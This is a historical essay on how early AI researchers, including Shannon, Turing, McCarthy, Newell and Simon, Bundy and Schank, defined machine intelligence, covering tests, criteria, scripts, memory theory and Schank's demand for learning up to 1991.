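# Competing definitions of machine intelligence, from Schank and Brooks to the safety debates of 2026

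## The first definitions, 1950 to 1980

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how to make machines, especially computer programs, behave intelligently. Researchers began studying it soon after the first digital computers ran in the late 1940s, and they have disagreed ever since about what "intelligently" means. Some based their definitions on conversation, others on symbol handling, knowledge, or success in reaching goals. The disagreement matters in practice because the same machine can count as intelligent under one definition but not another.

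Chess programs are the oldest case. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how to write one in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A program can't follow every line of play to the end. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves in a typical game, there are some 10^120 variations, and a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon's program would look only a few moves ahead and score the positions it reached, counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. It would assume that the opponent always makes the most damaging reply, and choose the move with the best worst-case score. In Shannon's example, three possible moves have worst-case scores of +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first.

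Shannon pointed out that if skilful chess takes thought, as people generally believe, then a program that plays it well means we must either admit that a machine can think or narrow what we mean by thinking. By 1974 the better programs had tournament ratings of about 1750, on a scale where master level begins at 2200. John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, chose the narrower meaning in a draft article for general readers (McCarthy 1974). He granted that a good chess program needs mechanisms that serve other intellectual activities too, but it "can't do anything but play chess", and a truly intelligent program would learn the game as a person does and go on to other problems. Everyone in this dispute agrees about what the program does. They disagree about whether intelligence is skill at a task that takes thought in people, in which case the program is intelligent, or a general ability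 that its owner can turn to new tasks, in which case it is not.

A definition of intelligence is a statement of what intelligence is, a criterion is a condition that a system must meet to count as intelligent, and a test is a procedure for checking whether it does. Suppose someone defines intelligence as a general ability to solve problems. A sensible criterion might be that a program can learn new games, and a test might be to give it the rules of a game nobody has played before and see how well it plays after a week. A chess match is also a test, but a poor one for that definition, because a program can win at chess without being able to learn new games.

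### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing offered a test instead of a definition. He thought that answering "Can machines think?" by looking at how people ordinarily use the words would amount to taking a Gallup poll, so he replaced the question with a game.

Turing's game starts with three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C) and type their answers to C's questions, so that their voices don't identify them. C has to work out which is the woman, while A tries to mislead C and B tries to help. B's best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman helps little because A can say the same. A machine then takes A's place, and the question becomes whether C is wrong as often as before. Later in the paper a man plays B, so C is in effect trying to tell a person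 from a machine. This is roughly what people now call the Turing test. Turing allowed only digital computers as the machine players. He argued that this restriction loses nothing, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states.

Typing also separates intellectual capacities from physical ones. Turing saw no point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he wanted the interrogator to be free to ask about almost any field of human activity. In his sample questions, the witness declines to write a sonnet and takes fifteen seconds to find mate in a chess problem with two kings and a rook. The witness also spends thirty seconds on a sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. The error may well be deliberate, since Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose so that its accuracy didn't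 give it away. Chess is only one of many topics in this test, and Shannon's program could have handled the chess problem but not the request for a sonnet.

Passing Turing's test would be evidence that a machine thinks, by the standard people apply to one another. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had declared in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that someone else thinks is to be that person. In practice, people settle for "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Examiners already play a version of the game when they question a candidate aloud to find out whether he understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. Turing imagined such an examination for a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". Asked why not a winter's day,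 the machine answers that nobody wants that comparison; reminded that Christmas is a winter's day, it answers that the phrase means a typical one. If a machine could keep this up, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call it an easy contrivance. Passing would not prove that the machine had feelings, and Turing did not claim that it would. He thought consciousness was mysterious but did not think the mystery had to be solved first.

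The strength of the evidence depends on who asks the questions and for how long. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy described the game as one against a "knowledgeable observer", and added that some people are easily led into crediting a rather dumb program with intelligence. Turing's own forecast had a lower bar. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. On BBC radio in 1952, he said it would take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who recounts the broadcast in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, concludes that he never predicted that a machine would pass around the year 2000. The two forecasts are compatible if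 five minutes with an average interrogator was a milestone and the unrestricted game was the real test. Proudfoot also quotes him as saying in the same programme, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking", which is hard to reconcile with the common view that he meant the game as a definition.

Failing Turing's imitation game shows much less than passing it. A man who pretended to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and faulty arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he cannot think. Turing raised the corresponding worry that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that nobody need worry about it if some machine does play the game well. That is true, but it doesn't help us judge machines that play badly. McCarthy called the test "one-sided" because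 a machine that passes should count as intelligent, but a machine that knows too little about people to imitate one might be intelligent too.

### The Dartmouth conjecture and the ability to achieve goals

The field got its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon. They wanted ten men to spend two months of 1956 at Dartmouth College working on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They hoped for machines that would use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve.

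The conjecture is about what researchers can describe, and it doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Researchers can take a feature of intelligence, describe it, program the description and see what happens. The conjecture does assume that intelligence has features they can study one at a time, an assumption that recurs in almost everything McCarthy wrote afterwards. The proposal's varied topics include networks of artificial neurons, ways of measuring how hard a calculation is, and a guess that creative thinking is competent thinking plus some randomness guided by intuition, which the proposers found attractive but clearly incomplete. McCarthy and colleagues came close to stating a criterion for intelligence when they wrote that a "truly intelligent machine" would probably carry out something like self-improvement.

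In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), McCarthy objects when his interviewer speaks of using computers to imitate intelligence. He says the aim was to make computers *be* intelligent, since intelligence is the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. His view differs from Turing's, whose machine has to pass for a person.

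By 2007 McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes physical advantages such as strong arms and good eyesight. The definition doesn't mention people, so animals and machines can have intelligence too, in varying kinds and degrees. McCarthy refused to treat "Is this machine intelligent or not?" as a yes-or-no question. He suggested that a program that does impressive work with well-understood mechanisms is "somewhat intelligent". That seems the fairest verdict on the chess program, and it is consistent with his 1974 complaint if "truly intelligent" means much further along the same scale.

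The definition leaves two gaps. McCarthy admitted the first, which is that nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. His later wording, in *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1988), is worse because it is circular. It states AI's aim as machines that outdo people at problems and goals "requiring intelligence". The second gap is the word "goal", since it is unclear whether a thermostat, for example, has one. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises a 2016 essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton answers with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. This is workable, but it makes intelligence depend partly on an observer, and much of the appeal of McCarthy's definition was that it removed the observer.

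### The symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University measured intelligence much as McCarthy did, by a system's ability to achieve stated ends despite the variations and difficulties it meets. Their 1975 lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976, added a claim about which systems can have that ability.

Newell and Simon began by defining a *physical symbol system*. Its symbols are physical patterns, which combine into larger structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions, so that over time the machine produces an evolving collection of them. Patterns become symbols through *designation*. An expression designates an object if, through the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Shannon's chess program, for example, keeps a number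 for each square, with 4 for a White rook and −4 for a Black one. The 4 designates a rook because the program's choice of moves depends, through that number, on where the rook stands. The system also needs *interpretation*, the ability to carry out a process when given an expression that designates it, as a computer does when it runs an instruction from its own memory. The definition also requires that a symbol can designate anything, that expressions last until something changes them, and that the system can hold an essentially unlimited number of them. Newell and Simon noted that such a system closely resembles an ordinary general-purpose computer.

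The hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "General" means that the system can act with the same scope as humans. In any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity, it can behave in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of its environment. "Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system of adequate size can, with further organisation, show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. In the terms used above, the hypothesis is a proposed criterion, with the added claim that everything that satisfies the definition also meets the criterion.

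Newell and Simon insisted that the hypothesis was empirical and could be false, but its claim of necessity is easier to refute than its claim of sufficiency. A failed program is little evidence against sufficiency, because a defender can always reply that the right organisation has yet to be found. A generally intelligent symbol-manipulating program would prove sufficiency, and in 1975 they could point to a widening range of programs for puzzles, scheduling, language and vision, though none was general. Necessity would be refuted by a single generally intelligent system that does not work by symbols. Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which kept its importance although many diseases are not caused by germs, but a claim of necessity is false if it has even one exception. Their evidence for necessity came partly from psychology, where symbol-manipulating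 programs modelled how people solve problems (some of the mechanisms came from transcripts of subjects thinking aloud). They also cited the lack of any rival theory of comparable precision, but the lack of a rival in 1975 is weak support for a claim about every possible mind.

The strength of the hypothesis also depends on what counts as a symbol. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* cites David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau on a loose reading, under which the zeros and ones in a computer's memory, or the signals from a robot's sensors, are symbols too. The sufficiency claim then means only that intelligence can run on a digital machine, which anyone who is not a dualist or a mystic would accept. Under the strict reading, where symbols have to designate things, the claim is bold and may be wrong. Newell and Simon clearly meant the strict reading. They stressed that they were proposing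 a specific architecture, which went well beyond the claim that a universal computer can carry out any specified computation.

A symbolic account of intelligence explains little about bodies. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1982), Nils Nilsson argued for excluding low-level vision and muscle control from the definition of AI because the technology behind them seems quite different from the technology behind reasoning. A few years later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks would attack both the reliance on symbols and the exclusion of vision and movement.

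### A few powerful methods, or a great deal of knowledge

The symbol system hypothesis does not explain what makes a symbol system good at solving problems. Newell and Simon's answer was heuristic search. Stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. In chess, it is easy to test for checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so a player has to try alternatives and judge them by rough measures. Newell and Simon concluded that, since no real system can try everything, its intelligence "consists in making wise choices of what to do next".

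On this view, the goal is a method that improves the choices whatever the subject. One good method was the alpha-beta heuristic, which lets a program ignore a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that makes the line worse than one it already has. McCarthy estimated that without it a program might examine a million positions to learn what it could have learned from a thousand. The heuristic works for other games as well as chess. The General Problem Solver, a program developed partly from those thinking-aloud transcripts, was an attempt to separate problem-solving from any particular kind of problem.

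By the later 1970s many researchers had given up on general methods. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert described a shift from what Minsky and Papert had named the "power" strategy, which seeks a uniform gain in computing or deductive strength, to a "knowledge" strategy, which seeks better ways to express and use many particular kinds of knowledge. Their reason was that programs relying on uniform search had proved hopelessly inefficient on complex problems that require a lot of knowledge. McCarthy, who was not in their group at MIT, reported the same trouble with programs that proved theorems by one general method. They produced many trivial conclusions, and nobody had a good way to give them hints about the subject.

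Goldstein and Papert's best example is a pair of sentences, "John tickled the girl with the feather" and "John tickled the girl with the funny nose". The grammar is the same, so parsing alone cannot determine whether "with" introduces what John used or something the girl has. A five-year-old understands that John used the feather and that the nose is the girl's, because the child knows what feathers and noses are for. Goldstein and Papert proposed to attach such facts to the words. "Tickle" would have slots for who tickles, who is tickled and what is used, along with the information that feathers are typical instruments and noses are not.

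They concluded from this that a young child already has the hardware needed for intelligence, and that a very clever adult may differ from the child mainly in what he or she knows. Their disagreement with researchers seeking general methods was about where to look first, since they counted general problem-solving schemes, and even knowledge about how to learn, as knowledge. A program with plenty of knowledge can still be narrow. MYCIN, a medical program of 1974, diagnosed blood infections better than medical students or practising doctors as long as its users respected its limits. But McCarthy pointed out that it had information about bacteria, symptoms and treatments and none about patients, hospitals or death, so its users had to supply the common sense.

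McCarthy wanted a program to be general both in what it knows and in its ability to use that knowledge. He tried to list what a general intelligence must know about: events in time, the effects of its own and other people's actions, material objects (including itself), how to compare situations, and knowledge and how to get it. He then abandoned the list, writing, "We do not know what a general intelligence has to know."

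### Why the target recedes

Shannon had foreseen that people might respond to a chess machine by narrowing their idea of thinking, and they largely did. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the win to brute force. Similarly, once programs could reliably recognize speech and read printed text, people saw them as ordinary engineering. Tesler's theorem, a well-known quip, defines AI as whatever nobody has done yet. Some serious definitions come close to this. Maloof, in *Mark's Fav Definitions of AI* (2015), lists one by Minsky from 1988, under which the field tries to make machines do things "that people consider to require intelligence". Under this definition, chess is no longer part of AI if people stop believing it requires intelligence once a machine can play it.

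Before machines had achieved much, Turing noticed one reason people dismiss their achievements. He wrote that explaining how a machine could do something supposedly impossible makes little impression, because people consider the method, being mechanical, "really rather base". He also suspected vanity, since people like to believe that they are superior to the rest of creation, and intellectuals more than most because they value thinking so highly.

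But it can also be reasonable to drop a test for machines when it works only because of a correlation found in people. Chess looked like a good test because people who play it well tend to have many other abilities. The Computer History Museum's *Opening Moves* describes the early hope that if a computer could play chess, other problems that seemed to need human intelligence might be solvable too. Computers, however, came to play chess well without gaining those other abilities. McCarthy gives a similar example from IQ testing. The number of digits a child can repeat back is a good guide to the child's other intellectual abilities, but the task is trivial for even a very limited computer. Dropping such a test for machines doesn't require a change in the definition of intelligence.

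For chess, the dates support this more charitable reading. Shannon wrote in Scientific American in February 1950, when the chess machine was still a plan, that its chief weakness was that it "will not learn by its mistakes". McCarthy asked for learning in 1974, when the best programs were still hundreds of rating points short of a master. Roger Schank, whose features of intelligence date from the 1980s, was dissatisfied with chess programs well before Deep Blue. None of them was inventing an excuse after a defeat. The charge of moving the goalposts better fits a critic who calls a task decisive in advance and finds fault with it only after a machine has done it.

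McCarthy had a different complaint about computer chess. He thought winning had become the goal. He liked the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess is the *Drosophila* of AI, meaning that researchers could use it to study the mechanisms of intelligence, as geneticists use fruit flies to study heredity. But he wrote that chess research had developed as if geneticists had started breeding fruit flies for racing. The programs won by substituting huge amounts of computation for understanding, so their victories taught researchers little about how people play with so much less computation.

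### A collection of mechanisms

In *Defining intelligence*, a short note from December 1983, McCarthy (1983) called the effort to define intelligence "not very fruitful" for AI or cognitive science. He thought AI needed instead to identify many intellectual mechanisms and analyse them separately, such as tree search, pattern matching, learning from experience, communication, logical inference, and inference whose conclusions may have to be withdrawn (a bird can fly, until it turns out to be a penguin). Every program of the day had only a few of these mechanisms, and others surely remained to be discovered. He acknowledged, however, that decades of work on human intelligence had failed to isolate separate abilities, and that a single general factor, *g*, accounted for almost all of the variation between people.

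He then attempted a definition anyway. An intelligent entity is "good at" understanding what it observes or hears about the situation where it must act, and at deciding what to do, assuming it has goals. He deliberately left "understanding", "goals" and several other terms undefined, and compared them to the charmed quark, which physicists do not define by any single measurement either. He added that successful action may demonstrate understanding but is not the same thing, which rules out treating any one test as the definition.

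This is sensible advice to researchers, and it explains how the field could make progress for decades without settling what it was about. But it offers no way to judge whether a whole machine is intelligent, because if nobody can complete the collection of mechanisms, there is no point at which a system has enough of them. It also offers no way to rank systems with different mechanisms, such as a program with superb search and no language and one that converses well but plans badly. The view also depends on someone being able to identify the mechanisms inside a machine. Turing deliberately allowed his game to include a machine that works even though its builders, having developed it largely by experiment, cannot satisfactorily describe how. An interrogator could question such a machine right away, whereas McCarthy would first have to find out what was in it.

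## Schank's features of intelligence and the demand for learning, 1983 to 1991

In 1983, McCarthy listed learning from experience as one of many intellectual mechanisms. That same year Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, made it the definition of the whole field. In *The Current State Of AI*, he wrote that AI is the science of giving programs "the ability to change themselves for the better" as a result of their own experience. He admitted that defining AI this way would "disqualify most of its practitioners". Most of his own group's work also failed to meet the definition, since almost none of its programs changed with experience.

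Schank's example was a program that reads stories, which was Yale's speciality. If it gets the same story three times in a row, it does the same work each time, as if the story were new. A person would be bored or annoyed by the third reading, or would at least notice the repetition. Schank thought this failure destroyed the program's credibility as an intelligent system, however sophisticated its handling of the story. The example is a good one because a single reading would never reveal the fault, and someone who questioned the program about one story might well be impressed.

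Schank expected a learning program to do more than store new facts. It would predict how events in its domain would turn out. When a prediction failed, it would work out why, correct the rule that caused the error and recognise the situation the next time. He wanted a single theory of this process to cover forecasting the weather, playing chess and coaching a football team. In his view, a program that needed all its knowledge put in at the start was not really intelligent.

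Schank conceded that the demand would have made little sense earlier, because researchers first had to find out what people learn and had spent years on ways to represent knowledge. He also had a practical motive. Companies had begun to buy expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and Schank saw researchers writing one for yet another subject (his example was making paint) and calling it science. He thought a doctoral thesis in AI should now add to what is known about learning.

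### Bundy's reply

Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh replied to Schank in the same magazine later that year. In *The Nature of AI*, Bundy (1983) distinguished four definitions of AI in Schank's article and agreed with one of them. The four were the study of how people think, the attempt to create a certain kind of technology, the writing of programs that learn, and the use of algorithms to study processes in every field of inquiry. Schank had also mentioned a fifth, getting machines to do what only people had done before, but had dropped it because every success would shift the boundary.

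Bundy quickly dismissed Schank's learning definition. He wrote that anyone who clarifies a vague term may exclude some of its uses but has to pay attention to how most people use it. Otherwise we are in a "Humpty Dumpty" world where words mean whatever the speaker wants. Schank's definition excluded most previous work in AI, and Bundy asked what that work should be called instead. The definition made sense to him only as part of an attempt to build an "all-singing, all-dancing, artificial person". Such a program must learn because people learn, but by the same reasoning it must also sing and dance. He thought AI in that sense would probably not exist for another hundred years.

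The objection about usage is sound. Schank presented a criterion for intelligence as the definition of a research field, and a field can include plenty of work on things that are not yet intelligent. The joke about singing is less fair. Schank demanded learning because he thought it was what makes people intelligent, not merely because people do it, and nobody thinks singing is what makes people intelligent.

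Bundy's own definition covers what he took most AI researchers to be doing most of the time, which he called mainstream AI. It investigates "computational techniques which have the potential for exhibiting intelligent behavior". He compared it to applied mathematics, which studies the parts of mathematics that can model physical events and supplies the results to physicists and engineers. Mainstream AI similarly supplies techniques to psychologists, who test whether people think that way, and to engineers, who build products. Bundy noted that the analogy fails in one respect, because computational psychologists believe that human thinking is a kind of calculation, while nobody believes that planets calculate the gravitational forces between them.

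This leaves "intelligent behavior" undefined, which is a gap if the question is what intelligence is, but Bundy wanted a standard for judging research. Referees often disagreed about whether to accept the same paper, and he blamed this partly on confusion about what the field was for. By Schank's standard, a thesis describing one more rule-based expert system is worthless unless it bears on learning, while by Bundy's it can be good research if it shows where rules stop working. He cited the difficulties Max Bramer had in rebuilding MYCIN, the program that diagnosed blood infections, with EMYCIN, a general tool for writing such programs. Students usually hid such difficulties for fear of losing their doctorates, though Bundy thought they were the only interesting part.

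The two also disagreed about method. Schank wanted researchers to build large integrated systems that made some attempt at a whole task, because nobody could judge a parser on its own. Bundy agreed that somebody had to put the parts together, but thought a field that built only complex systems would "wallow in confusion".

### Five features

A list of features avoids Bundy's complaint about usage, because it can describe intelligence without excluding anyone's work from the field. Schank and Owens (1987) used such a list in *Ten Problems in Artificial Intelligence*. They began with chess machines, which by then played well and sold for a few hundred dollars, yet nobody called them intelligent in any general sense. Schank and Owens blamed researchers for never being clear about what they expected. Researchers who wanted a machine that plays well had succeeded, while those who wanted a replica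 of the human mind would have to accept oddities such as a machine that computes by counting on its fingers. Neither aim satisfied Schank and Owens, so they asked what intelligence is in any person, animal or machine.

Their first feature is *communication*. We can't talk with rocks or trees, and we can get only a little across to dogs and cats. A small child may know something about physics, but we have to discuss it in terms the child understands. Schank and Owens admitted many exceptions. An intelligent traveller may not speak the local language, and some people of acknowledged intelligence are impossible to talk to. Ease of communication depends on both parties, so it seems better to treat it as evidence of intelligence than as a part of it.

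*Internal knowledge* is knowledge of oneself, especially of what one knows. An intelligent person doesn't work out half a solution when the other half depends on a fact he knows he lacks and can't reasonably get. Schank and Owens suspected that only humans reason about their own knowledge. We can't find out what dogs know about their own mental states, and the programs of the day reasoned about their own knowledge only in rudimentary and unconvincing ways. The only ways to check for internal knowledge were to ask questions and watch behaviour, which Schank and Owens considered subjective.

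*World knowledge* is an awareness of the outside world, with the ability to find and use information about it when needed. It requires memory, because an intelligent entity has to interpret each new experience in terms of old ones and build up its knowledge as it goes. The story program failed to do this on its second and third readings.

The fourth feature is *intentionality*, by which they meant goal-driven behaviour (philosophers use the word to mean that thoughts are about things). Intelligent entities know what they want and often know how to get it. An oak tree has few goals and few plans, while a person in a complex society has many of both. But the number of plans is a poor measure, because a computer could store as many as anyone liked. How appropriately and flexibly an entity can apply its plans to new situations matters more, and is a better criterion than simply having goals.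 It comes in degrees, and it can be tested by changing the situation and seeing whether the plan changes to suit.

*Creativity* has a wide range. At the bottom, an animal finds a new route to its food when something blocks the old one. Higher up, someone uses a plan from one area of life to reach a goal in another. At the top are Newtonian mechanics and linear perspective, which gave people new ways to understand or depict the world. The simplest cases are hard to distinguish from flexible planning, which is probably why Schank and Owens assumed that every intelligent entity has some creativity.

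The 1987 report treats learning as part of world knowledge, not as one of the five features in its own right. Schank published the list again in *AI Magazine*, Vol. 8 No. 4 (1987), and later in a book, as *What is AI anyway?* (Schank 1990). The design theorist Richard Coyne, summarising the book version, puts learning from experience under creativity, along with making new plans and adapting to change. Anyone who lists learning as a separate feature has merged Schank's list with his 1983 definition.

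The wording also differs on self-knowledge and goals. In the passages of the article that Coyne quotes in *Designing Information Technology in the Postmodern Age* (1995), intelligent entities should know when they need something and what they think about it, and "should know that they know it". This is closer to self-awareness than to the practical matter of not starting a problem one can't finish. The quoted sentence on goal-driven behaviour requires knowing that one wants something and having a plan to get it, but omits the condition about novel situations. The 1987 report is stronger on both points because each of its formulations describes something an observer could look for.

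### Must an intelligent being have all five?

Schank and Owens gave conflicting answers about whether an intelligent being must have every feature. In their abstract, they describe the features as aspects that "every human, animal or intelligent machine must, to some degree, exhibit". In the body, they write that a being "could lack any one of them and still be considered to be intelligent". These statements can't both be right, because a being that lacks a feature doesn't exhibit it to any degree.

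If the five features are necessary, as the abstract says, one clear failure is enough to show that a machine is not intelligent. If they are only typical, as the body says, a machine might lack one and still qualify, but Schank and Owens did not say how many it would need, or how much of each. Their examples fit the looser reading better. The brilliant person whom nobody can talk to is still intelligent, and so, presumably, is the dog whose knowledge of its own mind we can't check.

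But the looser reading is hard to reconcile with the demand for learning, which they repeated at the end of the report. They wrote that it was time "to demand actual learning of our programs" and that the tasks associated with learning had to inform work on everything else. Perhaps the demand was a standard for research and the list a description of intelligent beings. They said the ten research problems they drew from the list were goals and benchmarks, not the ultimate definition of AI. Derek Partridge, an editor of the 1990 book, read the list similarly. He wrote in the *Introduction* that Schank offered the features he considered critical because he had no definition to offer.

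Schank's list does not explain why there are five features, or why these five. The Cogsweb Project's *But What Is Intelligence?* lists three: intentionality, flexibility and "productive laziness". It also declines to define intelligence, and it leaves out communication and self-knowledge. Both lists include "intentionality", but *But What Is Intelligence?* uses the word in the philosophers' sense, for internal states that are about things.

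### How a program represents what John took

Schank came to study learning through his work on language. *Language and Memory* (Schank, 1980), a history of his own work, explains that he wanted a way to represent meaning that was independent of any particular language. People can translate easily from one language to another and, he thought, in a sense think in neither. He developed *conceptual dependency*, a notation that expresses simple actions in terms of about a dozen primitive ones.

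The sentences "John took a bus to New York" and "John took an aspirin" share a subject and a verb but describe different events. Conceptual dependency represents the first as an act of PTRANS, the physical transfer of something from one place to another. John is both the actor and the object moved, New York is the destination, and the bus is the instrument. It represents the second as an act of INGEST, in which John is the actor and the object, a medicine of the type aspirin, goes to his mouth. "John went to New York by bus" should have the same representation as the first sentence, because the notation has to show similarities in meaning that the wording obscures, without adding false ones.

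A program chooses between these structures using rules attached to the word "took". If the object is a means of transport, the program builds a structure for travel. If it is a medicine, the structure is for ingestion, and if it is a person, with a party or something similar as the destination, the structure is for a date. The travel rule also works for "John took a hovercraft across the Channel", a sentence the program may never have processed. Like the facts that Goldstein and Papert wanted to attach to "tickle", these rules contain knowledge of the world as well as of English. For example, a policeman who takes the bus home after work is a passenger, but a bus driver who takes the bus back to the garage is driving it.

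The primitives' main use was to organise inference. Suppose someone is offered a piece of chocolate and answers "I just had an ice cream cone", meaning no. To understand this, a program must infer that being given chocolate lets a person eat it, that eating it would produce a certain feeling, and that the ice cream has already produced that feeling. But almost any fact allows many inferences. Schank and Owens imagined five from the first fact and five more from each of those, and at that rate the sixth step alone adds more than 15,000. The notation was also clumsy for anything complicated, and representing "John bet Sam fifty dollars that the Mets would win the World Series" took about two pages.

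Schank's next device, the *script*, stores a familiar sequence of events with the inferences already made. The restaurant script covers entering, sitting down, ordering, eating, paying, tipping and leaving. If a man with a notepad comes to the table, a program with this script doesn't have to work out who he is, because the script already includes a waiter. Scripts made routine stories manageable, but the program still had to pick the right one. Schank and Owens give the example of John, who needs to make a phone call, has no change, and walks into a diner. A program that chooses scripts by location will predict that he will order a meal.

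In their harder case, an undercover agent follows a suspect into a hardware store, sees the suspect looking at him nervously, and buys some rope from the display beside him. He buys it only to look inconspicuous, because buying things is what people do in hardware stores. No script about undercover agents would mention rope, and reasoning that started from rope would never arrive at the agent's motive. Schank and Owens said they didn't know how to solve this without exhaustively searching everything the program knew.

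### Why understanding a story should change the reader

Scripts were also wrong as a model of memory, and Schank's case for learning rests largely on this failure. The psychologists Bower, Black and Turner found in 1979 that people confuse stories about visits to the dentist with stories about visits to the doctor. That should not happen if the mind stores the two kinds of story under separate scripts. Schank concluded that people have no complete dentist script. Instead, the mind combines more general pieces when it needs them, such as a waiting-room scene that many kinds of visit share. He called the structures that hold such material *memory organization packets*, or MOPs. He admitted that AI researchers had missed the problem because their programs hardly ever remembered anything, and so had no memories to confuse.

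In this theory, the structures that interpret an experience also store it. Someone who knows McDonald's and goes to Burger King for the first time will think of McDonald's, expect much the same routine, and remember Burger King as a McDonald's with certain differences. The next visit then starts from a slightly different memory. If understanding works this way, understanding a story always changes the reader. The program that read one story three times without noticing the repetition therefore hadn't understood it even the first time, at least in the sense Schank now gave the word. This argument is much better than the remark about boredom, but it depends on a theory of human memory that he supported with a few experiments and a lot of anecdotes.

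By 1987 the Yale group was studying what people do when their expectations fail. They asked people to explain the death of Swale, a champion racehorse found dead in his stall at the age of three. Hardly anyone reasoned from first principles. One common answer drew on the case of Jim Fixx, who wrote books about jogging and died of a heart attack. Swale didn't jog, but racing strained him physically as jogging did Fixx, so the explanation could be adapted to give a plausible cause, a hidden heart defect. Schank and Owens called stored explanations like this one *explanation patterns*. A good explanation repairs the expectation that failed, which is learning, and they used "creativity" to mean applying a pattern where it doesn't quite fit.

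So the five features are less independent than they look, because world knowledge, learning and creativity all depend here on finding the right memory and adapting it. Schank and Owens divided creativity into those two problems, retrieval and adaptation, and thought both "in principle amenable" to a mechanical treatment, though they did not claim to have solved either.

### SAM, FRUMP and ATRANS

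In *Where's the AI?* (Schank, 1991), Schank describes what became of the script programs. In 1976 his students built SAM, the first program to summarise, paraphrase and translate newspaper stories and answer questions about them, but it was slow and could read only a few stories in a few domains. FRUMP, which followed in 1978, was much faster, largely because it looked only for the gist and drew fewer inferences. It succeeded on about 75 per cent of the stories in the roughly fifty domains it covered.

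The part of the US Defense Department that had paid for FRUMP wanted to use it. Schank had to hire people to write more domain knowledge into the program by hand, work he would soon say an intelligent program should do for itself. After a year, FRUMP was only slightly more robust. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference panel at which Schank recalled telling a colleague a decade earlier that he could do what he had planned within ten years. He hadn't done it, and he now thought that even fifty years might be too few.

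ATRANS, a program from the company Schank founded in the early 1980s, read the messages that banks send one another about international money transfers. Several banks were still running it in 1991. Schank described it as a FRUMP for one very narrow domain. It took about thirty person-years of work on top of everything that had gone into SAM and FRUMP, much of it spent on details such as the abbreviations of bank names. His programmers complained that they had come to do AI and asked where it was. This history is a problem for anyone who ranks programs by intelligence, because banks used ATRANS, while FRUMP had a far wider range but its sponsor couldn't use it.

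### "Where's the AI?"

By 1991 Schank was building educational software at Northwestern University, where his visitors and programmers kept asking him the same question. He traced it to four views of what AI is. Some people expected a magic bullet, a technique that would make a machine intelligent without anyone having to give it knowledge. Others, influenced by companies that sold expert systems, looked for an "inference engine", the part of the program that applies the rules. Schank thought this part was fairly simple software, and that the real AI lay in working out what experts know and how to represent it. People with the "gee whiz" view seriously believed Tesler's theorem, that AI is whatever no machine has done yet.

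The fourth view, his own, was that real AI means a machine that learns. He now accepted the consequence that Bundy had objected to, and wrote that by this definition nobody had yet done any AI. That claim is too strong if we take the 1983 wording literally. Schank and Owens mention a program that Patrick Winston wrote in 1970, which worked out definitions of simple block structures from examples and counterexamples. It changed for the better through experience, though only in a toy world, so Schank must have meant much broader learning. In a much later interview, IEET's *Why Tech Giants Are Not Pursuing "Intelligent" AI*, he still described intelligence as "getting smarter with every interaction", which he said computers don't do.

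Schank used a different criterion, *scaling up*, to tell existing programs apart, since nothing satisfied his definition. He recalled that when he came to Yale in 1974, a junior colleague had written a program that could tell which number from one to ten someone had spoken. It compared the sound with a stored prototype of each number and chose the closest. Schank decided that this was not AI, because the deeper problem was to recognise any word, and the same method would need hundreds of thousands of prototypes to do that. He held that an AI solution must be likely to work for the larger problem behind the small one.

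He applied the same reasoning to SHRDLU, a language program that Terry Winograd had published in 1972. By Schank's count, it worked on 31 examples. Anyone could get the same performance in a day by matching 31 sentences to 31 responses, so SHRDLU was better than that only if its method would extend to other sentences. Winograd believed it would, but Schank did not. Chess programs raised the further question of whether a method extends to other kinds of problem. Schank thought fast search through chess positions taught us nothing about how to represent and use knowledge elsewhere.

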